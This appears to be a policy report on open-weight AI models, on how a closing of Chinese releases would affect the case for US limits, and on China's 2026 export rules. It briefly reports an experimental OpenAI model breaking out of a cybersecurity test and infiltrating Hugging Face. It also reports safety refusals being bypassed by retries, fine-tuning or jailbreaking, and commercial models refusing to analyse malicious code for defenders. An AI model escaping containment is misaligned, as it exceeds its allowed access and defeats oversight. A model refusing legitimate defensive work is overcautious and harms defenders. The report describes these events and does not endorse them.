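# How a Closed Chinese Frontier Would Affect the Case for US Limits on Open-Weight Releases

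## Open weights and the argument that China makes limits pointless

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Since early 2025, Chinese laboratories have published many of the most capable open-weight models, while the leading American companies have kept their best models on their own servers. US officials, companies and researchers disagree about whether American law should limit open-weight releases. Much of the disagreement concerns China, because a limit on American models may achieve very little if a comparable Chinese model is free to download. This argument assumes that Chinese laboratories will keep publishing their models, and they might stop.

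### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A language model is a very long calculation. The program takes in text as numbers, multiplies them through a series of large tables, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The entries in the tables are the weights. To set them, the developer runs the model over enormous amounts of text, and later over tasks with graded answers. After each batch, a procedure nudges every weight slightly in whichever direction would have improved the result. Most of the money goes into the weights. The code around them is comparatively short, and competent engineers can rewrite it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it is harder than storing it. Hedlin (2026) pointed out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*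 that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others are small enough for a personal device.

An "open weights" release includes less than an "open source" one, though newspapers often use the terms as synonyms. Someone who has only the weights can use and alter the model but cannot retrace how the developer made it. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) kept "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covered sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

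With hosted access, the model's weights stay on the developer's servers, which do the calculation. Users send requests through a website or an app, or a company's software sends them through a programming interface (API), and only the answers are sent back. The US companies Anthropic and OpenAI offer their main models, Claude and GPT, this way. The developer can log requests, replace the model overnight, or cut off one customer or all of them. When someone downloads the weights, whoever holds the copy has those powers instead.

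A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. It can take down the download page, but existing copies keep working and their holders can pass them on. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July that defends open weights and whose backers include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepts that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This permanence is also part of the appeal of open weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists among their benefits a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw.

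Much of what stops a hosted model from helping a criminal sits outside the model. Monitoring systems look for suspicious patterns of use, classifiers (separate programs, often small models themselves) screen requests and answers, and the company bans offenders. All of these require control over access, as AISI noted, so none of them comes with a downloaded model. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, does carry over because its effects are stored in the weights. But anyone who has the weights can often undo it by training the model a little further, which is called fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, lists jailbreaking alongside fine-tuning as another way around refusals. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model doesn't refuse it. AISI's testers barely needed either method with DeepSeek V4-Pro,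 a Chinese open-weight model. It occasionally declined a hacking exercise, and they got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

Refusals can also hinder defenders. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hall writes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and then turned to a Chinese open-weight model. The signers of the July letter argue more generally that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability.

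A rule that limits only some models needs a measurable cutoff, and a common candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a cutoff might be set at 10^26 FLOP. A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, but can test a model's capability only once the model exists. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, makes compute a less reliable guide to capability because it lets a developer reach a given ability with less training compute. It requires only answers from a hosted service, not the first model's weights, so other developers may be able to reproduce some of a model's abilities even if its weights are never published.

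### The position at the end of 2026

In early December 2026 the strongest publicly available model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is available only as a hosted service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it at 368 on a progress index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stood at 337, a level closed models had reached about three months earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, stood at 323. However, Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo scored 65.4 to Kimi's 58.6 on a private set of tasks from its own businesses, though a company's in-house test is weaker evidence than an outside index. When Hedlin listed leading open-weight models in September, all four (GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8) were Chinese. Mozilla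 found that in August seven of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models, were Chinese models with open weights.

### Release limits and origin-based restrictions

A headline about a ban on open models can refer to either of two different policies. A release limit is a US rule that forbids, delays or attaches conditions to the publication of weights by developers under US law, and it would bind Amazon or Meta as publishers. An origin-based restriction is a US rule against using models made in a particular country. It would bind a company such as Airbnb, which runs its customer service agent on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. Taken alone, Mozilla's remark that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the summer of 2026 could mean either.

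Many of the measures Washington considered that year singled out companies or models because they were Chinese. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that US companies may not supply without a licence. The administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. A month later, officials were weighing procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings instead of an outright ban, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises Axios reporting. By November the plan under discussion was milder still. It would make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to three people cited in *Trump administration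 weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. These measures reflect concerns about American dependence on Chinese technology and the alleged theft of American work through distillation, over which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July. As of the Reuters story, the administration had not acted against any Chinese AI company.

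Release limits have had less official attention. On 4 August the White House showed the main AI companies a pre-release testing framework that excludes American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models", 2026) relayed US media reports, based on people who knew of the plan, that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would go to the government for testing, and that even this was voluntary. Open-weight models might come under review later if their abilities jumped. The exclusion is a little odd, since open-weight models, unlike closed ones, cannot be withdrawn after release.

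Firmer proposals exist, and a release limit need not be a ban. According to *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by a supporter of open weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting to ban open weights but supported mandatory safety testing for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Requiring a test before publication counts as a release limit here because it puts a condition on release. The July letter's signers asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

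Freely available Chinese models are the reason for an origin-based restriction, and they are also the main reason to doubt that a release limit would work. An origin-based restriction can change which models Airbnb runs, but the files would remain on servers all over the world, and someone planning a cyberattack would ignore the restriction. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing weights, a release limit could accomplish more. An origin-based restriction would apply to fewer new models, although Chinese hosted services would remain.

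### The argument in four steps

Critics of release limits often argue from what is already out there. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that he could not see what the alternative was: once capable models are free to download, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious people elsewhere from obtaining similar abilities. The general idea is counterfactual availability, meaning what people could obtain anyway if a particular release did not happen. Where it is high, stopping the release removes little from the world. The argument for rethinking limits takes this point as its first premise and then supposes that the Chinese supply dries up:

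1. US limits on open weights are pointless while equivalent Chinese weights are free.
2. Chinese laboratories stop publishing their best weights.
3. US limits would then reduce what the world can download.
4. So US limits become more defensible.

Step 1 gives one reason why limits fail, but removing that reason does not show that limits succeed, so step 3 needs its own support. Step 3 assumes that no developer in a third country fills the gap, and that American companies would otherwise publish something better than what people already have. Even if Moonshot never released another file, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be on thousands of machines. A limit on Ergo in December 2026 would have withheld little, because a model with a higher overall score was already free. A limit on a later American model, stronger than anything the Chinese laboratories had published before they closed, would withhold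 much more.

The word "equivalent" also makes step 1 narrower than it sounds. By Raschka's figures, no downloadable model matches Claude Fable 5.2. If Anthropic proposed to publish that model's weights, the existence of Kimi would be a poor reason to allow it, whatever Beijing did next.

Step 4 claims only that US limits would become more defensible than they were, and they could still be bad policy. Even that claim could be wrong, because closure in China would make an American limit more harmful as well as more effective: researchers, small firms and defenders who can now fall back on Chinese models would have fewer alternatives. On the other hand, one of the standard objections to limits would lose force. Hedlin argues that if the United States abandoned open weights, Chinese models with weaker safeguards would spread everywhere in their place, which assumes that China keeps supplying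 them. Later sections cover each step in turn.

Step 2 had not happened by December 2026. Observers have predicted it since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) noted in August that open releases had continued. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Stanford HAI, 2025) had warned that continued support from the Chinese government was not guaranteed. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed new controls on AI exports, which *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (Yicai Global, 2026) described as a draft revision of an existing catalogue. Days later, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. According to *China won't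 stop its AI from going global* (2026), the same account said the proposed controls would not cover overseas use through websites, apps and APIs. On that reading, Chinese laboratories could stop publishing their best weights and still sell access to the same models worldwide.

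## What a closed Chinese frontier means

A closed Chinese frontier is one where the leading Chinese developers do not publish the weights of their most capable models, whether by choice or by order. This definition does not settle every case. In late 2026 Alibaba was selling access to its newest flagship model without publishing the weights, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was doing the same with Doubao, its main family of models. Moonshot did publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but twelve days after launch and with some hacking material left out of the training. An American official could count any or none of these as the start of closure.

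### Degrees of closure

Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, recommends a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman for the idea that openness is a gradient, which depends on such things as the licence, the cost of running the model and access to its training data. For the question of Chinese closure, what matters is who can get a developer's best model, in what form, and when. There are roughly seven possibilities:

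1. **Full publication.** The developer posts the weights of its best model on launch day.
2. **Delayed publication.** The developer sells hosted access first, and the weights follow days, months or years later.
3. **Filtered publication.** The developer removes some abilities, such as writing attack code, and then publishes.
4. **Smaller models only.** The developer keeps its largest model on its own servers and publishes weaker relatives.
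5. **Hosted access at home and abroad.** Nobody outside gets weights, but customers in any country can use the model through an app or API.
6. **Domestic access only.** Users outside China cannot use the model at all.
7. **No release.** The developer keeps the model for itself or for the state.

A developer can combine these approaches. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released late and filtered, and Alibaba offers its largest Qwen4 model as a hosted service while promising to publish smaller ones. Licence terms vary independently of these choices. According to Stanford HAI, Alibaba limited its largest Qwen 2.5 model to research use in 2024, and both Alibaba and DeepSeek moved to looser licences in 2025. A stricter licence would matter to a company like Airbnb, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who already had the weights.

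An official weighing a release limit should ask what someone who ignores licences and laws could download. Full publication gives that person the developer's best model, and publication after a short delay or with a light filter gives them nearly the same thing. If the developer offers only hosted access, or none, that person has nothing new to download, although foreign customers can still use a hosted model and competitors can try to distil it. Publishing smaller models could resemble either case, depending on how much weaker they are.

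### Late and filtered releases: Moonshot and Z.ai

In 2026 Moonshot habitually sold access to its models first and published the weights soon afterwards. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, date the upload of the full weights to 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October. Kimi's launch post promised the weights by 4 November, and Moonshot met that date. Until then, as Maier (2026) observed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, "open-weight" described only an intention, and nobody outside the company could check the model's scores. Mozilla's September ranking labelled such models separately as "weights promised, not shipped". Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, took about as long. It released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and the weights two weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls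 as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

Delays this short barely affect what the world can download. By Raschka's method, the weights of K3.1 Pro were 64 days behind the closed frontier when they came out, and only twelve of those days were due to Moonshot's delay in releasing them. A long delay would matter more. Mozilla estimated that the length of task an open model can complete doubles roughly every four months. On that trend, a model whose weights came out a year late would complete tasks about an eighth as long as its developer's newest model could, and an official could reasonably treat that developer as closed.

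Filtering is harder to judge. AsiaOne (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot reduced the attack abilities of K3.1 Pro at a time of growing fear about AI-assisted hacking. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company did this by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights. Maier found the launch post unusually frank about how the company had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Officials need to know how much ability the filter left. If the published model is still better at attacks than anything people could already download, its release gives attackers something new, and it counts as open for cybersecurity purposes.

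A filter could also remove all the hacking ability a new model had gained over its predecessor. The developer would then have published its best model for coding and financial research while closing the frontier for attacks. Because closure can be partial in this way, anyone who cites it in support of a limit needs to name the ability that has become scarce. Removing material from training is probably harder to undo than refusal training, because whoever downloads the weights has to teach the model something it never learned. But Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training (further training after the main run over text), and K3's weights have been public since July. A group with enough money could attempt an unfiltered version of that post-training itself.

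Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 does not fit any sensible definition of closure. Z.ai reported that the model's hacking abilities had advanced faster than it expected during post-training, and it still published the weights. The US standards agency NIST rated GLM-5.3 the strongest model for cyber work among the open-weight models it evaluated, and put it about four months behind the US frontier. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview.

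Z.ai had kept its flagship model proprietary before, in 2024. Li Zixuan, one of its directors, said in an interview that Cheung and Wang quote that the company's leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek published R1. Baidu's chief executive had been among China's strongest advocates of proprietary models, Stanford HAI noted, until the company published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Because companies have reversed themselves this completely, one closed launch is weak evidence that the next will be closed.

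### Flagships without weights: Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba has gone back and forth on releasing the weights of its top models. It published most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max, its top model at the time, only through an API. On 3 August 2026 it launched Qwen3.8-Max, which it called its largest and most capable model so far (ChinaTechNews, *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap*, 2026). It published the weights, a first for a Max model according to a post on a Korean developers' forum (PyTorchKR, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, 2026). On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max, and Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reported that the company was keeping this model closed. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* ("Alibaba officially releases Qwen4") added that small and medium-sized Qwen4 models would follow as open releases in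 stages. A day after the launch, PyTorchKR found no Qwen4 weights on Hugging Face, and no sizes or dates for the promised models.

A dispute inside Alibaba may explain some of this. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that the company's technical staff wanted to release weights in full while managers prioritized API revenue. Cheung and Wang, who relay the reports, add that the split may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. The account is second-hand, and it predates both the opening of Qwen3.8-Max and the withholding of its successor, so any decision Alibaba made in January was not final.

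For an American official, Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed was one company withholding its flagship, and it had very little effect on what people could obtain. On Work360, Alibaba's own test of professional tasks, Qwen4-Max scored 52.69, about a tenth higher than the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max at 47.74, according to 杨 (2026), in *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* ("Qwen4-Max officially launches"). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents that Alibaba also included in its charts, Stan reports that Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1, whose weights anyone could already download, scored 67.2. Qwen4-Max did lead every compared model on four of the sixteen benchmarks Alibaba published, so the best Chinese model for some purposes may now be a hosted one. Stan also notes that Alibaba removed data meant to build attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training set even though it had no plan to publish the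 weights, so filtering is not always a preparation for release.

ByteDance is the most consistently closed of the four companies, but a careless count would list it as open. Stanford HAI includes it among the large Chinese firms that develop open models, and its researchers do publish some, such as Ouro, which reuses the same group of layers to gain depth. They released it in October 2025, as 邓 and 张 (2026) note in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* ("ByteDance Seed shares its thinking on large models for the first time"). But ByteDance keeps its commercial models on its own servers, which is why a definition has to be based on a developer's best model. ByteDance's closure is also weak evidence of any change, because the argument for rethinking US limits depends on the supply of open Chinese models disappearing, and Doubao's weights were never part of that supply. ByteDance's closed models aren't obviously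 better than everyone else's, either. Zhu Wenjia, a manager of its model team, said on 3 December that it was still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A working definition

These cases suggest defining the Chinese frontier as closed when, for a sustained period, no leading Chinese developer publishes weights close to its own best model. "Sustained", "leading" and "close" need specific values, and the ones proposed here are judgements that an official could set differently.

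"Leading" has to cover more than the top one or two firms. Stanford HAI counted over a dozen Chinese organisations publishing powerful models at the end of 2025. A list of leading firms for late 2026 might consist of Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and MiniMax.

Releasing weights "close" to launch can mean releasing them within three months of the day the developer first offers the model to customers, without a filter that removes the ability at issue. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open-weight model led the best American one by about three months in December 2026, so a longer wait would have used up that lead. Under this rule, Alibaba's position is still undecided, because it would have until mid-February 2027 to publish Qwen4-Max.

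"Sustained" has to mean longer than the ordinary pauses between releases. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models has no Chinese entry between GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, and nobody would say that China closed that spring. Six months seems a safe threshold, though an official would then learn of a real closure half a year late.

The definition compares a developer's published weights with its own best model, not with the American frontier, because a laboratory that publishes everything and still falls behind has not closed. Its weakness would still matter to US policy, because a US limit would then withhold more capability. Raschka warns that laboratories may reach a given score with private models well before they release anything, so outsiders can compare published weights only with the best model the developer offers. A company that stopped releasing models altogether,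 hosted or downloadable, might look as if it had stopped making progress.

### Why one open laboratory is enough

The best published model determines how capable a model anyone can download, regardless of how many companies publish, because everyone can copy the same file. A company that withholds its model therefore makes a difference only if that model would have been the best one published. In early December 2026, Doubao and Alibaba's newest flagship were both closed, but the best downloadable model was still Chinese because Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro.

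The remaining open laboratory does have to be a good one, which is why the definition includes the word "leading." If the only company still publishing were a year behind the others, an attacker would have noticeably weaker models to work with.

The frontier is therefore hard to close completely through separate company decisions. If the six companies listed above decided independently, and each had only a one in four chance of staying open, at least one would stay open about 82% of the time. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. Stanford HAI describes how the success of permissively licensed models put pressure on other developers to publish, and similar pressure could push companies to close if closed models began to earn much more. But each company that closes also leaves more of the world's developers as potential users for the companies that stay open.

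A state order removes that protection, because it can bind every laboratory at once. For an American official, this matters mainly because it affects how long the gap will last. Alibaba can reverse itself with its next launch, while laboratories under an order would have to wait for the government to lift it. An order could also be selective. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed in May 2026, at a roundtable convened by a court of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file with regulators, frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed. Under such a scheme, China could go on publishing dozens of models a year and still meet the definition of a closed frontier, if the models it held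 back were far enough ahead of the ones it released. EconoTimes reported that the controls two ministries proposed in October leave out remote use but would cover restricted technology that a company sends abroad for customers to run themselves.

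## China's 2026 rules on exporting model weights

### From a court roundtable to a draft rule

Chen Bing presented his three-tier scheme in May 2026, at a roundtable held by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court. The roundtable did not make law, but its speakers identified the difficulty that any Chinese rule on weights must address. Gu Lingyun of Peking University, whom Cheung and Wang quote, worried that published weights cannot be recalled and that nobody can see where modified copies go. Gu also called open weights "digital infrastructure" with implications for sovereignty. A bank or an army that holds the weights can run a model offline, and no provider can cut it off.

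Chen's scheme accommodates both points. It would leave ordinary models almost unrestricted and keep the most sensitive ones in China, though it would allow even these to be opened somewhat within a strictly controlled scope. Huang Li, whom Cheung and Wang also discuss, sorted models by what they can do. Huang's negative list would bar publication of any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. The government's October draft rule has elements of both approaches.

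*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, described a month of meetings between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of its three unnamed sources said the participants had discussed limits on the most advanced models, both open and closed. One source said officials had talked about treating any leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law. The scope of the limits was unsettled, and they might cover only future models. The ministry did not comment.

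A blocked takeover also contributed to the rules. Manus, a start-up with a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus called it off in August. 荣 (2026) argues in the 南风窗 magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No getting away: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world") that the case did much to bring about the new export rules. The case probably explains why the draft covers changes of company ownership as well as model files.

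### What the ministries propose to control

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48 (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026). It invites comments on 40 proposed additions, 23 of them concerning AI, to China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. Of the 40, 14 would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list, which requires an export licence. The announcement also orders exporters to register certain transfers immediately.

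The thresholds are in an annex, and 荣 sets out the main ones. The ministries would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 2 trillion parameters, meaning weights;
- capability at the world's leading level, which the draft equates with a place in the global top ten.

They would also restrict models that provide services after training on China's "important data".

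Large Chinese models will usually reach the parameter limit before the compute limit. Most of them use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network works on each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, according to 字母榜's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026) ("8 trillion: Liang Wenfeng joins the race for size"). Training compute depends mostly on the active parameters. A common approximation is six operations per active parameter per token of training text, so a model with 49 billion active parameters would need about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek trained its 2024 model, V3, on about 15 trillion. The approximation leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add substantial compute, but a laboratory could still be well past 2 trillion parameters and far below the compute limit.

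字母榜 reported in September that DeepSeek was training a model of about 2 trillion parameters and planned to build one of 8 trillion. Alibaba was aiming for 5 to 10 trillion, and ByteDance was already training a model that might reach 10 trillion. If these plans hold, nearly every new flagship from the three firms will exceed the parameter limit and be a restricted technology, regardless of how well it performs.

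The top-ten test is vaguer because 荣 mentions no particular ranking, and rankings differ. A laboratory could not be sure before launch where its model would stand, and a few strong launches by rivals might push it out of the top ten soon afterwards. One advantage of a relative test is that regulators do not have to rewrite it as models improve, whereas the other two limits will look low within a few years unless the ministries raise them.

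The prohibited list includes large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", which the 2021 Data Security Law defines as data concerning national security, the lifelines of the economy, important matters of public welfare and major public interests. Little of this data should be on the public web, so the ban probably affects systems built for the state and strategic industries far more than general chatbots. The list also includes high-performance agents used mainly in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

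The entry on hacking is the one that could cover an ordinary frontier model. The ministries would prohibit the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, but would only restrict AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities. A strong general-purpose model can do both. An official could classify GLM-5.3, which has written working exploits, as malicious-code technology or as a language model that happens to write code. A laboratory that removes attack material from its training data, as Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro, could more easily argue that its model should be restricted at most.

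### What the ministries leave alone

A commerce ministry spokesperson explained the exemptions on the day of the notice, in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) ("Commerce ministry spokesperson answers questions on revising the export catalogue"). The test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Hosted access through an API, a website or an app does not count as such a transfer, even when the model is restricted. The rules also do not cover lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

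Technology that has already entered the public domain, through open-source release or academic papers, is also exempt. The wording covers only past releases, but for future ones the spokesperson promised automatic licences and similar conveniences that would generally let a company export as soon as it files (即报即出). *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) ("China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar"), a report in the Chinese business magazine 财新, made the same distinction between models that are already open and those that are not yet open.

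The rules are stricter about installing a model privately abroad than about releasing it openly. Putting a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers counts as a technology export, and the spokesperson offered automatic licences only for lower-risk arrangements, such as a cloud that the Chinese company owns overseas. A laboratory might therefore need fuller permission to install a model for one bank in Singapore than to post it on Hugging Face, where anyone, including the bank, could download it. This difference makes more sense if the ministries mainly want to keep the benefits of openness while stopping foreign buyers from acquiring Chinese technology privately than if they want to stop sensitive weights from spreading.

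The draft resembles the US AI diffusion framework of January 2025, which Washington rescinded two days before it was due to apply. That framework would have required licences to export advanced closed weights but, as Cheung and Wang note, did not cover published weights. The Chinese draft is a little stricter on publication, since a company would have to apply for a licence to release a restricted model openly.

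### The registration duty already in force

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. The notice sets no date for the final catalogue, and it is unclear whether the ministries have adopted one since. Until they do, nobody needs the new licences. The registration duty, however, took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies to the technologies in the draft annex, so the proposed thresholds already determine who must report to the ministry, even though the ministries could still change them.

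A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The commerce ministry can add other cases by notice. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Companies must judge for themselves whether they are covered. Those that register must give the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value on the registration form.

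Registering means filing a report, and the notice describes no approval step or waiting period. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics similarly said of the licences that, in most cases, an export control is not a ban (China Money Network, *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology*, 2026).

The notice's list of cases does not name the publishing of weights, but an open licence permits people abroad to use the technology, and at least one developer acted on that reading. 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reported on 23 October that MiniMax had told the Hong Kong stock exchange it had completed the registration it needed to open-source several models and license them overseas. The filing covered both recently released models and ones MiniMax expected to release, so a laboratory can apparently register before a launch. It is not public how MiniMax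 filled in the recipient and destination boxes for an open release, which anyone can receive.

The evidence about DeepSeek is thinner and rests on a 22 October announcement by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster that had been explaining tiered control of open models to a general audience since July. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account's assurance that companies could continue their commercial plans "as usual". Such an account has an interest in reassuring foreign customers, and it did not say which DeepSeek models were involved. Still, two firms finished the process within about a week of the notice, and MiniMax reported its own clearance in a stock exchange filing.

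### How the tests apply to Kimi and other models

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the parameter test regardless of its training compute or ranking. Moonshot published its weights in July, so they are exempt as public technology.

K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model in early December, presumably has about 2.8 trillion weights, like Kimi K3. The two differ by extra post-training, which normally changes the values of existing weights without adding any. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the registration duty was in force. On MiniMax's reading of the notice, Moonshot should have registered the release first. It is unclear whether Moonshot did so, but if it did, this caused no visible delay, because the weights came out on schedule.

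| Model | Parameters | Weights | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Public since July | Meets the size test; exempt as already public |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Public | Meets the size test; exempt as already public |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Public | Below the size test but in the top ten; exempt as already public |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Probably 2.8 trillion | Public since 4 November | Meets the size test; registration probably due; exempt once the catalogue takes effect |
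| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Closed | Meets the size test; licence needed for installation on customers' servers abroad |

The draft would restrict ERNIE 5.0 more than the other models discussed here. 荣 points out that ERNIE 5.0 cannot use the public-domain exemption because Baidu has not released its weights. Baidu could still sell access to the model worldwide through an API.

The draft would first affect the next generation of open models. If Moonshot published a successor to Kimi K3 after the catalogue took effect, it would need a licence, which the ministry has promised to grant automatically. Small models should be unaffected. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, published on 4 December, has a name that indicates 35 billion parameters, less than 2% of the limit.

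### DeepSeek's own conditions for release

On 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk. No Chinese law required this, as far as public accounts show, and the policy applies only to DeepSeek. It focuses on what a model can do and how dangerous that is, whereas the ministries' main tests are size, compute and rank.

DeepSeek assesses four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, meaning that humans could no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy; opening its strongest models will face stricter review"), explains that the company treats releasing weights and launching a hosted service as separate decisions. Whenever it intends to publish a model, it tests that model without the protections that run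 on its servers. It also distinguishes what a model can do, such as deceive people, from what it tends to do.

In each area DeepSeek then compares the new model with existing ones and puts it in one of three tiers:

- **L1:** weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model passes the applicable safety tests.
- **L2:** equal to or stronger than the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models that companies offer through controlled channels. DeepSeek must also check the model against its risk limits, apply mitigations strictly and obtain approval.
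- **L3:** level with the frontier or beyond it. DeepSeek may publish only if documented tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its limits.

A new ethics committee must approve any release of weights at L2 or above. It has at least seven members, from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can bring in outside experts. If the risk is unacceptable, the release does not go ahead.

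The tiers reflect how much a model's release would add to what anyone can already download. An L1 model is no better in a given area than models already available, so publishing it adds little. An L2 model would be better than any of them, and an L3 model would make public the abilities that companies now keep on their servers. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each area and ignores overall benchmark rank. A model could outperform every open rival at coding and still be L1 for biological risk.

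Any DeepSeek flagship intended as the best open model will probably reach L2 in at least one area and go before the committee. L3 should be rare while Chinese models stay behind the closed American ones. But the reference points for both levels depend on what other companies release. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing, the strongest open model would stay the same, and more of DeepSeek's later models would reach L2. A long pause in new American models would bring L3 closer, and DeepSeek would then face its strictest conditions when its own releases mattered most.

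The policy gives DeepSeek grounds to withhold a model, but nobody outside DeepSeek can compel it to do so. Nearly everyone on the committee works for the company that wants to release the model, and 刘 doubts that such voluntary commitments hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek also says it remains committed to open weights and wants to preserve their value while managing the risks.

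### How close this comes to closure

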